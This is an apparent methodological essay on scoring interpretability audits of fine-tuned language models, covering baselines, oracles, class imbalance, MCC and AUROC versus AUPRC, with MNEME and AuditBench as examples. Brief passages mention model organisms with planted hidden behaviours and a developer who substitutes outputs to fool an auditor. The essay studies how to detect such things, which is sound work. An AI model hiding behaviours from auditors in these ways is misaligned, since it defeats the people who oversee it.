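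They also found a tool that had looked worse than it was. On a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, an earlier activation oracle had an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. It answered "No" to nearly everything, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases, and its AUROC was 0.83. A tool that is no more accurate than guessing may therefore have useful information but a badly placed threshold.

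### What a guess cannot find

Some white-box methods have clearly beaten auditors who could only ask questions. In one example from AuditBench, a model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. An agent that could only chat with the model discovered this in one of 16 runs, while an agent with sparse autoencoder features discovered it in eight. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent topics to ask about. Even in this example, two black-box tools with a helper succeeded in 15 runs each.

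Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report a larger white-box advantage in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran models from before and after fine-tuning on the same random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. Although the web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes began to produce recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

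An agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the general topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent without the information identified the topic for 39%, even with 50 questions. So if the developer keeps the topic secret, an auditor could recover it from the activations and then use it to guess the affected categories for the naive baseline.

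The method may work less well outside the laboratory. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting that occurs when all the training texts share one subject. It mostly disappeared when they mixed in unrelated text. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

Sometimes an auditor cannot succeed with black-box access. In another test by Goyal and colleagues, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's output for a different input. Probes given only the yes-or-no output had an AUROC of about 0.50 however much data they had, because the substituted output looks as plausible as the real one. Giving the probes the raw number behind the output raised the score by 0.08, and giving them access to the hidden layers raised it by a further 0.11. The audited models were small classifiers, not language models.

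A hidden assumption that rarely affects a model's replies is similarly hard to find from those replies alone. Kempf and colleagues examined a model that had learned to assume that its user is a woman. Both of their methods used only the model's replies, where the assumption hardly ever appeared, and neither detected it. Torrielli and colleagues report that an activation oracle is almost always right on the gender task, which uses models of the same kind. However, random guessing would be right half the time, and the auditor must first think to ask about gender.

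A more basic weakness of the naive guesser is that it can only name effects someone would expect from the topic. Kempf and colleagues also compared a model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. One unexpected change was that its average reply shrank from 496 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 68. Nobody would predict that from the words "risky financial advice". The method in which a language model simply read the replies found this change, while the one based on sparse autoencoders missed it. Unexpected effects are therefore a reason to examine the model, but doing so doesn't always require looking at its internals.

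Finding unexpected damage is a developer's main reason to pay for an audit, since any sensible developer would retest the related subjects anyway. Overall scores don't show how much of this damage a method finds. In the example audit, the naive guess missed four of the nine damaged categories. The detection method found six of the nine, which could include all four that the guess missed or only one of them. Its accuracy would be 92% either way.

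## What does an oracle with access to the ground truth show?

The simplest oracle copies the labels, so in the example audit its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all 100%. Kassem and colleagues include such an oracle and describe it as an upper bound on achievable performance.

The oracle's score may not be achievable by a method without access to the ground truth. Suppose the developer lost the exam results, and someone replaced them with nine of the 50 categories chosen at random. The oracle would still score 100% against those labels, although no other method could do better than guessing. The oracle's score is the same whether the activations contain everything an auditor needs or nothing, so a result "near the oracle" is just a result near 100%.

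An oracle that copies the labels is still a useful check on the scoring. If it gets less than 100%, either the code has a bug or the permitted answers cannot express the truth.

### Oracles with a stated limit

An oracle is more informative when it has to work under some of the method's restrictions, such as its vocabulary. MNEME describes features in words such as "law" or "chemistry", then matches each description to the closest MMLU subject. But MMLU has more than one subject about law. In Llama-3-8B, professional law lost 7.2 points, while jurisprudence was not among the ten largest drops. A feature described only as "law" cannot separate the two. If the example audit contained one such pair, with one category damaged and the other healthy, an oracle that had to flag both or neither would get 49 of the 50 categories right, so a method with that vocabulary could score at most 98%.

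Another kind of oracle can only choose among the method's own outputs. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) uses one in a task where a language model predicts how human annotators split over a label. The model makes several predictions for each example, and the oracle picks the one closest to the real split. Computing the oracle's score requires the human labels, but the score shows how much a better way of choosing could improve the results.

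An auditor could do the same with 20 settings of the detection method. If the best of the 20 lists scored 94%, choosing better among them could add at most two points to the method's 92%. The oracle should choose a whole list. If it can pick a different setting for each category, it will be right on every category where the settings disagree, because one of the two possible answers is always correct. It would then score 100% with two useless settings, one that flags everything and one that flags nothing. Even an oracle that chooses whole lists benefits from luck, because some lists score higher by chance.

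A third option is to give the oracle the fine-tuning data. MNEME works without this data, so Kassem and colleagues ran it through the crosscoder and compared the most activated features with those MNEME had identified. For 40% of the features, the meanings overlapped by more than 90%, and the rest matched less well. This is a reasonable test of how much of the data's content MNEME recovered, but not of whether it found the damage caused by fine-tuning, since a text about viruses does not show that the model will get worse at chemistry.

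### A probe trained on the right label

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. One of them, spurious correlation removal, tests whether an autoencoder represents separate concepts, such as a person's profession and gender, with separate features. The top of the scoring scale is the oracle's score.

1. Researchers train a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to tell professors from nurses. In an example from *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), every professor in the training set is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe learns gender along with profession.
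2. They test the probe on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions. Its accuracy there is A_base.
3. They find the features most closely tied to gender, set them to zero (an ablation), and test the same probe again. This accuracy is A_abl.
4. They train another probe directly on the intended label, profession. Its accuracy is A_oracle.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation recovers:

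(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a score of 1 means the ablation recovers the whole gap between the accuracy before the ablation and the oracle's accuracy, and 0 means it recovers none of that gap. With invented accuracies of 60% before the ablation, 74% after it and 95% for the oracle, the score is 14/35, or 0.40.

This oracle has an advantage that the biased probe lacked, but it can still make mistakes. If the activations contain little information about profession, A_oracle will be low, which lowers the top of the scale. The oracle is therefore a much better guide to what is possible than a copy of the labels. Its accuracy is not a strict maximum, because a more complex classifier might beat a linear probe.

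The division makes the score sensitive to noise when the oracle is barely more accurate than the biased probe. If A_base is 90% and A_oracle is 92%, one percentage point of noise in A_abl moves the score by 0.5.

The number of ablated features also affects the score. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, one autoencoder scores 0.094 with two features removed, 0.526 with 100 and 0.342 with 500. Ablating 500 features probably removes some information about profession too.

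In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used a different oracle to test the spurious correlation removal score, which itself has an oracle in its denominator. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on a synthetic model, in which researchers choose the true features, and built a perfect autoencoder by copying those features in. A sound measure should rank the perfect autoencoder first. With ten features removed, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. With 50 or more removed, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. The results varied a lot between versions of the synthetic model, so the size of the problem in real models is uncertain. But the score also fell as autoencoders trained on a real model, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using it.

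### Where the scale begins

The same formula works for an audit, with a baseline in place of the biased probe, and gives the share of the gap between baseline and oracle that the method closes. In the example audit, the oracle scores 100% and the method 92%, so the result depends only on the baseline.

| Baseline | Accuracy of the baseline | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag-all rule | 18% | 90% |
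| Fair coin | 50% | 84% |
| Random draw of seven | 73% | 70% |
| Flag-none rule | 82% | 56% |
| Naive guess, seven flags | 84% | 50% |
| Naive guess, five flags | 88% | 33% |

An auditor could truthfully report that the method closes 84%, 56% or 33% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the baseline, so the claim is meaningless unless the auditor names the baseline used.

When the baseline is the flag-none rule, the share is the method's lead over that rule, counted in categories, divided by the oracle's lead. This equals (true positives − false positives) / positives, which here is (6 − 1)/9, or 56%. The formula does not include the number of healthy categories. If the auditor added 50 healthy categories and the method flagged none of them, its accuracy would rise to 96% and the share measured from a fair coin would rise from 84% to 92%, but the share measured from flag-none would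 stay at 56%.

Some widely used scores start from a very weak baseline. "Loss recovered", another measure in *SAEBench*, measures how well a language model still predicts text when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. The untouched model sets the 100% mark, and the model with those activations set to zero, which can damage it badly, sets the 0% mark. Suppose the prediction error is 2.0 for the untouched model, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros. The autoencoder then scores 95%. If the 0% mark were instead set by a crude replacement for the activations that gave an error of 4, the same autoencoder would score 80%.

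Pries and colleagues argue that a scale should begin at the score of the best guess that ignores the input. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *The Dutch Scaler Performance Indicator*, turn this into a general method. They mix the expected confusion matrix of that guess with the oracle's, and calculate how large the oracle's share must be to match a classifier's score. For accuracy, that share equals the fraction of the gap between the guess and the oracle that the classifier closes. In one example, a classifier classified 94.7% of 227 tumours correctly. Calling every tumour benign would have been right for 66.1%, so the classifier closed 84.4% of the gap to the oracle's 100%.

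For other measures the two calculations differ. Their formulas give these results for the example audit:

| Measure | Method's score | Best blind guess | Share of the gap closed | Dutch Scaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 82% | 56% | 56% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 64% | 85% |
| Precision | 86% | 18% | 83% | 34% |

The best blind guess for F1 is to flag everything, which gives nine correct flags and 41 false ones. Mixing in the oracle keeps the correct flags and removes false ones. F1 reaches 0.75 once 35 of the false flags (85%) are gone. For precision, the Dutch Scaler starts from a single random flag, and adding about a third of the oracle's nine correct flags raises precision to 86%.

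Van de Bijl and colleagues say it is valid to average such figures across measures. I doubt the average would mean much here, because one method's figures are 34%, 56% and 85%.

Their oracle can also be imperfect, getting each item wrong with a fixed probability that the user takes from an expert's estimate or a theoretical limit on any classifier's performance. If the auditor assumed an error rate of 4%, the oracle would score 96%, and the method would close 10/14 of the gap between flag-none and the oracle, or 71% instead of 56%. This is more realistic if the assumption is right, but it also lets an auditor raise the result by assuming a worse oracle. At an error rate of 18%, the oracle would score no better than flag-none, leaving no gap to close. Van de Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle ignores correlations between items, and hope for better approximations. In an audit,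 label errors are likely to cluster among the categories closest to the cut-off.

### How certain the labels are

The oracle copies the ground-truth labels, including wrong ones. Kassem and colleagues count a subject as degraded if its accuracy fell significantly, but they do not give a threshold. The smallest of the ten drops they list for Zephyr-7B is in jurisprudence, from 0.7315 to 0.7037. These fractions fit 79 and 76 correct answers out of 108, so the drop appears to be three questions.

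A different set of 108 jurisprudence questions would have given somewhat different scores, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary for this reason. For one score p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 4.3 points here. For the difference between two independent scores, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 6.1 points. The drop of 2.8 points is less than half the standard error of the difference.

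The table repeats the calculation for all ten subjects. The question counts are inferred from the printed fractions in the same way.

| Subject (Zephyr-7B) | Drop in points | Questions | Correct answers lost | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 27.1 | 166 | 45 | 5.2 |
| Computer security | 21.0 | 100 | 21 | 6.9 |
| Professional medicine | 9.2 | 272 | 25 | 4.2 |
| College biology | 5.6 | 144 | 8 | 5.6 |
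| College chemistry | 4.0 | 100 | 4 | 7.1 |
| Moral scenarios | 3.7 | 895 | 33 | 2.2 |
| High school computer science | 3.0 | 100 | 3 | 7.0 |
| College computer science | 3.0 | 100 | 3 | 7.1 |
| College physics | 2.9 | 102 | 3 | 7.0 |
| Jurisprudence | 2.8 | 108 | 3 | 6.1 |

Only the first three drops are more than twice their standard error. Moral scenarios comes next, ahead of two subjects with larger drops, because its exam is much longer. A cut-off in percentage points doesn't account for exam length.

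These standard errors are probably too large, because both versions of the model answered the same questions. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many answers changed. If the only change was that the fine-tuned model got three jurisprudence questions wrong that it used to get right, the evidence is as strong as it can be for a net loss of three, but three random changes would still all be for the worse one time in eight. If ten answers got worse and seven got better, the net loss would be the same and the evidence much weaker. The subjects are also the ten largest drops from a longer list, so some of the smaller ones may be on the list by chance.

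#### One list of flags, three cut-offs

Suppose a method flagged the first four subjects in the table and nothing else.

| Cut-off | Damaged subjects | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | Share of the gap closed from flag-none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 points | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 points | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |

By this measure, the same four flags are worthless, perfect or mediocre depending on the cut-off, while the oracle scores 100% in every row. An auditor who chose the cut-off after seeing the flags could choose the result, so auditors should set the cut-off beforehand.

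A low cut-off also causes random changes to be labelled as damage. Suppose each category in the example audit has a 100-question exam, and ten answers change at random in each of the 41 healthy categories, with each change equally likely to be for better or worse. A cut-off of three points would label about seven healthy categories as damaged. A cut-off of five points would label about two, and a cut-off of ten almost certainly none. If the three-point labels also included all nine truly damaged categories, a method that found exactly those nine would score only about 86%. That would be a realistic ceiling for a method without access to the labels, 14 points below the oracle.

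A higher cut-off avoids these false labels but misses mild damage. Much longer exams help with both problems. Two independent tests would need about 2,100 questions each for a drop like the one in jurisprudence to reach two standard errors. If both versions of the model answered the same questions and a tenth of the answers changed, about 500 questions would be enough. If there aren't that many questions, an auditor can leave the borderline categories out of the score or report the score at several cut-offs. Publishing the drop and the number of questions for every category would let readers do this themselves.

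## Why does class imbalance inflate accuracy and precision?

The cut-off also changes the accuracy of an auditor who always gives the same answer. At a cut-off of ten points, two of the ten Zephyr-7B subjects above count as damaged, and an auditor who flags nothing gets 80% accuracy. At a cut-off of three points, eight count as damaged, and an auditor who flags everything gets 80%. A test set is imbalanced when one label is much more common than the other. Which scores the imbalance raises depends on which label is more common.

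When negatives dominate, flagging nothing gives a high accuracy of 1 − p, where p is the prevalence of positives. Flagging items at random gives a precision of p on average, which is low when positives are rare and high when they are common. Flagging everything also gives a precision of p, with a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is high when positives dominate.

| Prevalence | Flag-none: accuracy | Flag-all: accuracy and precision | Flag-all: F1 | Fair coin: accuracy | Fair coin: precision | Fair coin: F1 |
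|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.10 | 50% | 5% | 0.09 |
| 18% | 82% | 18% | 0.31 | 50% | 18% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.67 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.95 | 50% | 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

The example audit belongs in the second row, but treating the healthy categories as the positives would move it towards the fourth. Suppose the developer asks for a list of categories that fine-tuning did not damage. The 41 healthy categories are now the positives, and prevalence is 82%. The method names 43 categories as healthy and is right about 40 of them, so its precision is 93%, its recall 98% and its F1 0.95. The same judgements gave an F1 of 0.75 for finding damage. Calling every category healthy, which is equivalent to returning an empty list of damaged categories, has an F1 of 0.90. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models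 to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) includes this dependence on the choice of label among its reasons for advising against F1.

### Test sets with no negatives

At a prevalence of 100%, a false positive cannot occur because there is no healthy item to flag. Only two cells of the confusion matrix remain, true positives (TP) and false negatives (FN), and the usual measures simplify:

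- Precision is TP/(TP + 0), or 100% for any answer that flags something.
- Accuracy is TP/(TP + FN), which is the definition of recall.
- F1 is 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall.

The flag-all rule has a recall of 100%, so when the example audit leaves out the 41 healthy categories, the rule gets a perfect score on every measure and ties with the oracle.

| Answer | Accuracy (same as recall) | Precision | F1 |
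|---|---|---|---|
| Naive guess | 56% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Detection method | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Coin that flags 90% of items | 90% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Flag-all rule | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The detection method's main strength was that it did not flag 40 healthy categories. This test does not count those correct results, and a random baseline that usually guesses the same answer scores higher on it.

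Such sets can arise unintentionally. Reports on a fine-tuning run tend to list what changed, and a researcher may test a method by checking whether it finds those effects. Nobody has compiled a matching list of abilities that stayed the same. Tests on model organisms can also lack negative cases. Every target in the AuditBench tests has a planted behaviour, so the success rates measure recall. Without the limit of ten guesses, an auditor could reach 100% by naming every possible behaviour.

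Interpretability researchers often check a verbal explanation of a neuron by showing people the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and asking whether the explanation fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this procedure measures only recall, because the neuron is active on every input in the test. Its example is a neuron that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

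| Explanation | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Pet (correct) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Animal | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The raters would see only the dogs and the cat, which fit "animal" as well as "pet". They would not see the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which rule out "animal". Adding a few random inputs to the strongly activating ones may not be enough. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a common method that draws half the sample from the top 0.2% of activations and half at random. A correlation score computed on this sample often failed to detect that an explanation was far too broad, while the same score on a uniform sample almost always detected it.

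Auditors can also make the opposite mistake of retesting only the categories that a method flagged. This lets them measure the method's precision but not its recall, because they haven't examined the other categories.

### Precision at a different prevalence

Recall depends only on the positives, and the false positive rate, the share of negatives that a method flags, depends only on the negatives. Precision mixes the two groups. If R is recall and F is the false positive rate,

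precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) illustrates how class balance affects precision. If half of the positives are removed at random from a test set, recall and the false positive rate stay the same on average, but precision falls because all the false positives remain.

The table shows one method with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Prevalence | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of the better constant rule | F1 | F1 of flag-all |
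|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 95.0% | 99% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 49% | 94.8% | 95% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 18% | 80% | 94.1% | 82% | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 95% | 92.5% | 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 99% | 90.5% | 90% | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A paper that tested this method on a balanced set could report a precision of 95%, but about 85% of the method's flags would be wrong on data where one item in a hundred is affected. Accuracy would not reveal this problem, since it rises slightly as precision falls sharply. In the first two rows, the method is less accurate than flagging nothing, which happens whenever more than half of its flags are false. In the last row, flagging everything has a slightly higher F1 than the method.

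Prevalence can be very low in an audit. Nine damaged categories out of 50 is high, but a dictionary of sparse features may have thousands of entries, only a few of which changed during fine-tuning. If 20 of 10,000 features changed, the method in the table would find 18 of them and falsely flag 499 others.

#### Axelsson's warning

Axelsson (2000) applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, crediting the idea to earlier work by Matthews. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

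Axelsson then imagines a small office network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion, about 66% of its alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are real at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters much less, reducing the 66% to about 58%. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. He also doubts that people would keep responding to an alarm that is wrong half the time, though this is less certain because he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

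#### Restating a published precision

Anyone who knows a method's recall and false positive rate can use the formula to calculate its precision at a new prevalence. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends plotting precision over a range of prevalences, on a logarithmic scale, so that users can find the precision for their setting. Its example is a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. By the formula, its precision is 86% when one item in a hundred is positive and 38% when one in a thousand is.

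For the detection method in the example audit, R is 6/9 and F is 1/41, so at a prevalence of 1% its precision would be about 22%, down from 86%. But that false positive rate comes from a single false flag. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06% to 13%, which corresponds to precisions from 92% down to 5% at the same prevalence. Forty-one healthy categories are far too few to show how precise the method would be where damage is rare.

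The formula also assumes that the new negatives are as easy to recognise as the old ones. If the test contained only healthy subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning topic, and the method tends to flag related ones, its false positive rate could be much higher on a list that also included related ones.

### Scores that discount guessing

Several measures correct for the score that a constant answer or a blind guess would get. The simplest is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of negatives left unflagged. Balanced accuracy in the example audit is (6/9 + 40/41)/2, or 0.82. Both constant rules score 0.50, and a coin flip, whatever its bias, averages 0.50. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives informedness, which is 0.64 here. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) interprets informedness as the probability that a decision was informed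 rather than a guess.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a method achieved. Chance accuracy is what the method would score if its flags were unrelated to the labels. With seven flags and nine positives it is (7 × 9 + 43 × 41)/50², or 73%, the same as for a random draw of seven. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or 0.70, which means the method covers 70% of the accuracy gap between that random draw and the oracle.

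The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between flags and labels, with each coded as 0 or 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and in terms of the four cells it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the example audit, the Matthews correlation coefficient is (240 − 3)/√(7 × 9 × 41 × 43), or 0.71. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses this coefficient to pick the sparse features whose activity best matches a concept.

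The next table compares these measures on answers given earlier. The broad screening is the second method introduced with the empty list. It flagged all nine damaged categories and nine healthy ones.

| Answer | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-none rule | 82% | 0 | 0.50 | undefined | 0 |
| Flag-all rule | 18% | 0.31 | 0.50 | undefined | 0 |
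| Naive guess, ten flags | 82% | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Broad screening | 82% | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Detection method | 92% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Each of the three corrected measures gives different scores to the answers that tie at 82% accuracy. Balanced accuracy is highest for the broad screening because each of the nine damaged categories counts for much more than each of the 41 healthy ones. The Matthews correlation and kappa are highest for the detection method because half of the screening's flags are false.

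Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, favour the Matthews correlation because it is high only when a method does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, argue that it is also preferable to balanced accuracy. The method with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 0.925 at every prevalence, even at 1%, where 85% of its flags are false. *Mind your prevalence!* gives a formula for the Matthews correlation in terms of recall, specificity and prevalence, under which the method's score falls from 0.85 at 50% prevalence to 0.36 at 1%.

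That sensitivity also has a drawback. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that the Matthews correlation can become unstable under extreme imbalance. Even in the example audit, removing the one false flag would raise the correlation from 0.71 to 0.79, while balanced accuracy would rise by only 0.01.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested such measures in practice. They took the correct labels for a neuron's concept, added an equal number of wrong positive labels at random, and checked whether each measure's score fell by at least 0.001. A good measure's score should always fall, since half of the positive labels are now wrong. F1 fell in 99.8% of cases, accuracy in 70% and balanced accuracy in only 54%. Class imbalance explains the difference. If a neuron is active on one input in 10,000, the extra labels lower accuracy from 1 to 0.9999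 and balanced accuracy by half as much, but they lower F1 from 1 to 0.67. The 18 measures tested did not include the Matthews correlation, but ordinary correlation, which is equivalent to it for yes-or-no data, passed every test.

#### Putting a price on mistakes

Van Calster and colleagues advise against using any of these scores to decide whether a model is useful, because none of them includes the actual harm of a mistake. They recommend net benefit, which weights false positives by their harm and subtracts them from true positives. Suppose the developer would accept nine needless retests to find one damaged category. Net benefit, counted in categories, is then TP − FP/9. The detection method scores 5.9 and the broad screening 8.0, out of a possible 9. The naive guess and the flag-all rule both score 4.4.

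If a false flag were as harmful as a miss, net benefit would be TP − FP, which is how many more correct judgements the method makes than an empty list. Accuracy therefore treats the two errors as equally harmful, which is odd for an audit, where a miss does far more harm than a retest. The weakness of net benefit is that somebody has to choose the weight and, as with the cut-off for damage, should do so before seeing the flags.

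### Scoring a ranking instead of a list

Many detection methods score each item and flag those above a threshold. Researchers can then judge the whole ranking, so the result does not depend on the threshold. Suppose the detection method ranks the 50 categories and the damaged ones are at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 12, 20 and 30. The seven flagged categories are the top seven in this ranking.

Three measures are common:

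- AUROC, the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative, is also the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Here it is 0.89.
- Precision-recall area, or AUPRC, is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. A usual approximation averages the precision at the position of each damaged category, which gives 0.75.
- Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the highest recall possible without exceeding that rate. A limit of 5% allows two false flags among 41 healthy categories, and recall is then 67%.

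A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but the area under its precision-recall curve is about the prevalence, which is 0.18 here. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the precision-recall curve always ends at the flag-all rule, where recall is 100% and precision equals the prevalence.

Replacing each healthy category with ten that get the same score leaves AUROC at 0.89 and recall at a 5% false positive rate at 67%. The precision-recall area falls to 0.47, because ten times as many healthy categories now rank among the damaged ones. Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity to class balance makes the precision-recall area a better or worse measure when positives are rare.

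#### The case for precision-recall

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that readers draw the wrong conclusion from a ROC plot, the curve whose area is AUROC. The paper simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. At one threshold, the classifier found 500 positives in both tests, with 160 false positives in the first and 1,600 in the second. The ROC plots were identical, although about three-quarters of the positive predictions were correct in the first test and only about a quarter in the second.

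They also tested five programs that search for a type of small RNA gene in a worm's genome, where 111 of 13,555 candidates were real. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. That is better than the 0.008 expected from a random ranking, but most of the candidates it picked would still turn out to be false when checked in the laboratory. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but the highest precision-recall area, 0.106, so which program looked best depended on the measure.

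#### The case against it

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that a low score is not in itself more truthful, and that a measure used to compare models should be judged by which improvements it rewards. Their first theorem shows how the two measures differ. If the threshold is set at the score of each positive in turn, AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate at those thresholds. To get the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), each rate is first divided by the share of all items above the threshold, and the average is multiplied by the share of negatives before being subtracted from 1. Few items lie above a high threshold, so this division makes mistakes near the top of the ranking count for more in AUPRC.

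In the example ranking, swapping the healthy category in position 4 with the damaged one in position 5 raises AUROC by 0.003 and precision-recall area by 0.022. Moving the last damaged category up from position 30 to 29 also raises AUROC by 0.003, but it raises precision-recall area by only 0.001.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and precision-recall area should depend on the consequences of errors, regardless of prevalence. They recommend AUROC when misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. They recommend precision-recall area when each false positive is expensive, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules.

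They also prove that precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are common. In an audit, damage is presumably more common among subjects related to the fine-tuning topic, so a researcher who tuned a method by precision-recall area might improve it mainly on the subjects a naive guesser would already name. However, the theorem assumes well-calibrated scores for the low-prevalence group and an extreme difference in prevalence, and the effect was mild in tests on four real datasets.

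#### What the disagreement leaves for an auditor

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides address different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier focus mainly on what a reader can infer about the reliability of flags, while McDermott and colleagues focus on how to choose between models. McDermott and colleagues accept that AUROC may communicate performance poorly. Their stronger complaint is that researchers claim out of habit that precision-recall area is better under imbalance. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim, 167 of which cited no source for it.

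The claim is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats it and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC more specifically because its users need to limit the share of flags that are false, which a small false positive rate doesn't guarantee when negatives are plentiful. But Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, and object that the area under the precision-recall curve depends on prevalence and has no clear interpretation.

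AUROC does not depend on prevalence, the share of items that are damaged, so it is better for comparing audits in which that share differs. Areas under the precision-recall curve are comparable only at the same prevalence. But a developer deciding whether to act on a list of flags needs to know the precision at the prevalence they expect, and AUROC does not provide it.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is easier to relate to a workload, if the limit suits the setting. A limit of 5% allows two needless retests in the example audit and 499 in the dictionary of 10,000 features. Small audits have too few healthy categories for a strict limit. With 41 healthy categories, a limit of 1% allows no false flags, and the example method's recall drops to 33% because one healthy category happens to rank fourth.

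### Measures that need negatives

Several of these measures are undefined on a positives-only set because their formulas divide by the number of negatives. Others can be computed but do not measure detection.

| Measure | Value on a positives-only set |
|---|---|
| Precision | 100% for any answer that flags something |
| Accuracy | the same as recall |
| F1 | 2R/(1 + R) |
| Precision-recall area | 1 for any ranking |
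| Cohen's kappa | 0 for any answer except flag-all, for which it is undefined |
| False positive rate and specificity | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy and informedness | undefined |
| Matthews correlation | undefined |
| AUROC | undefined |
| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | undefined |

When a test set has no unaffected items, the measures that can still be computed and come out high are the ones papers report most often, so the results table can look complete. An auditor who tried to add a false positive rate would discover the problem at once, because that rate can't be computed without unaffected items. Adding a handful of them makes every measure computable, but is not enough to estimate the false positive rate precisely. One false flag among ten unaffected items is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

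## What do the three baselines show in the MNEME study of fine-tuning side effects?

Some of the scores that Kassem and colleagues report for MNEME are what a test set of only affected items would produce, but others are possible only if most of the items were unaffected. MNEME's lead over the naive baseline on the same exam can be 2, 17 or 46 percentage points, depending on which kind of test set produced the scores.

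### How MNEME flags a category

MNEME compares a model from before and after fine-tuning in four steps.

1. Kassem and colleagues run both models on the same general text, about 200 million tokens of it, and train a crosscoder on the activations from layer 14. The resulting dictionary has roughly 100,000 features or more, depending on the model.
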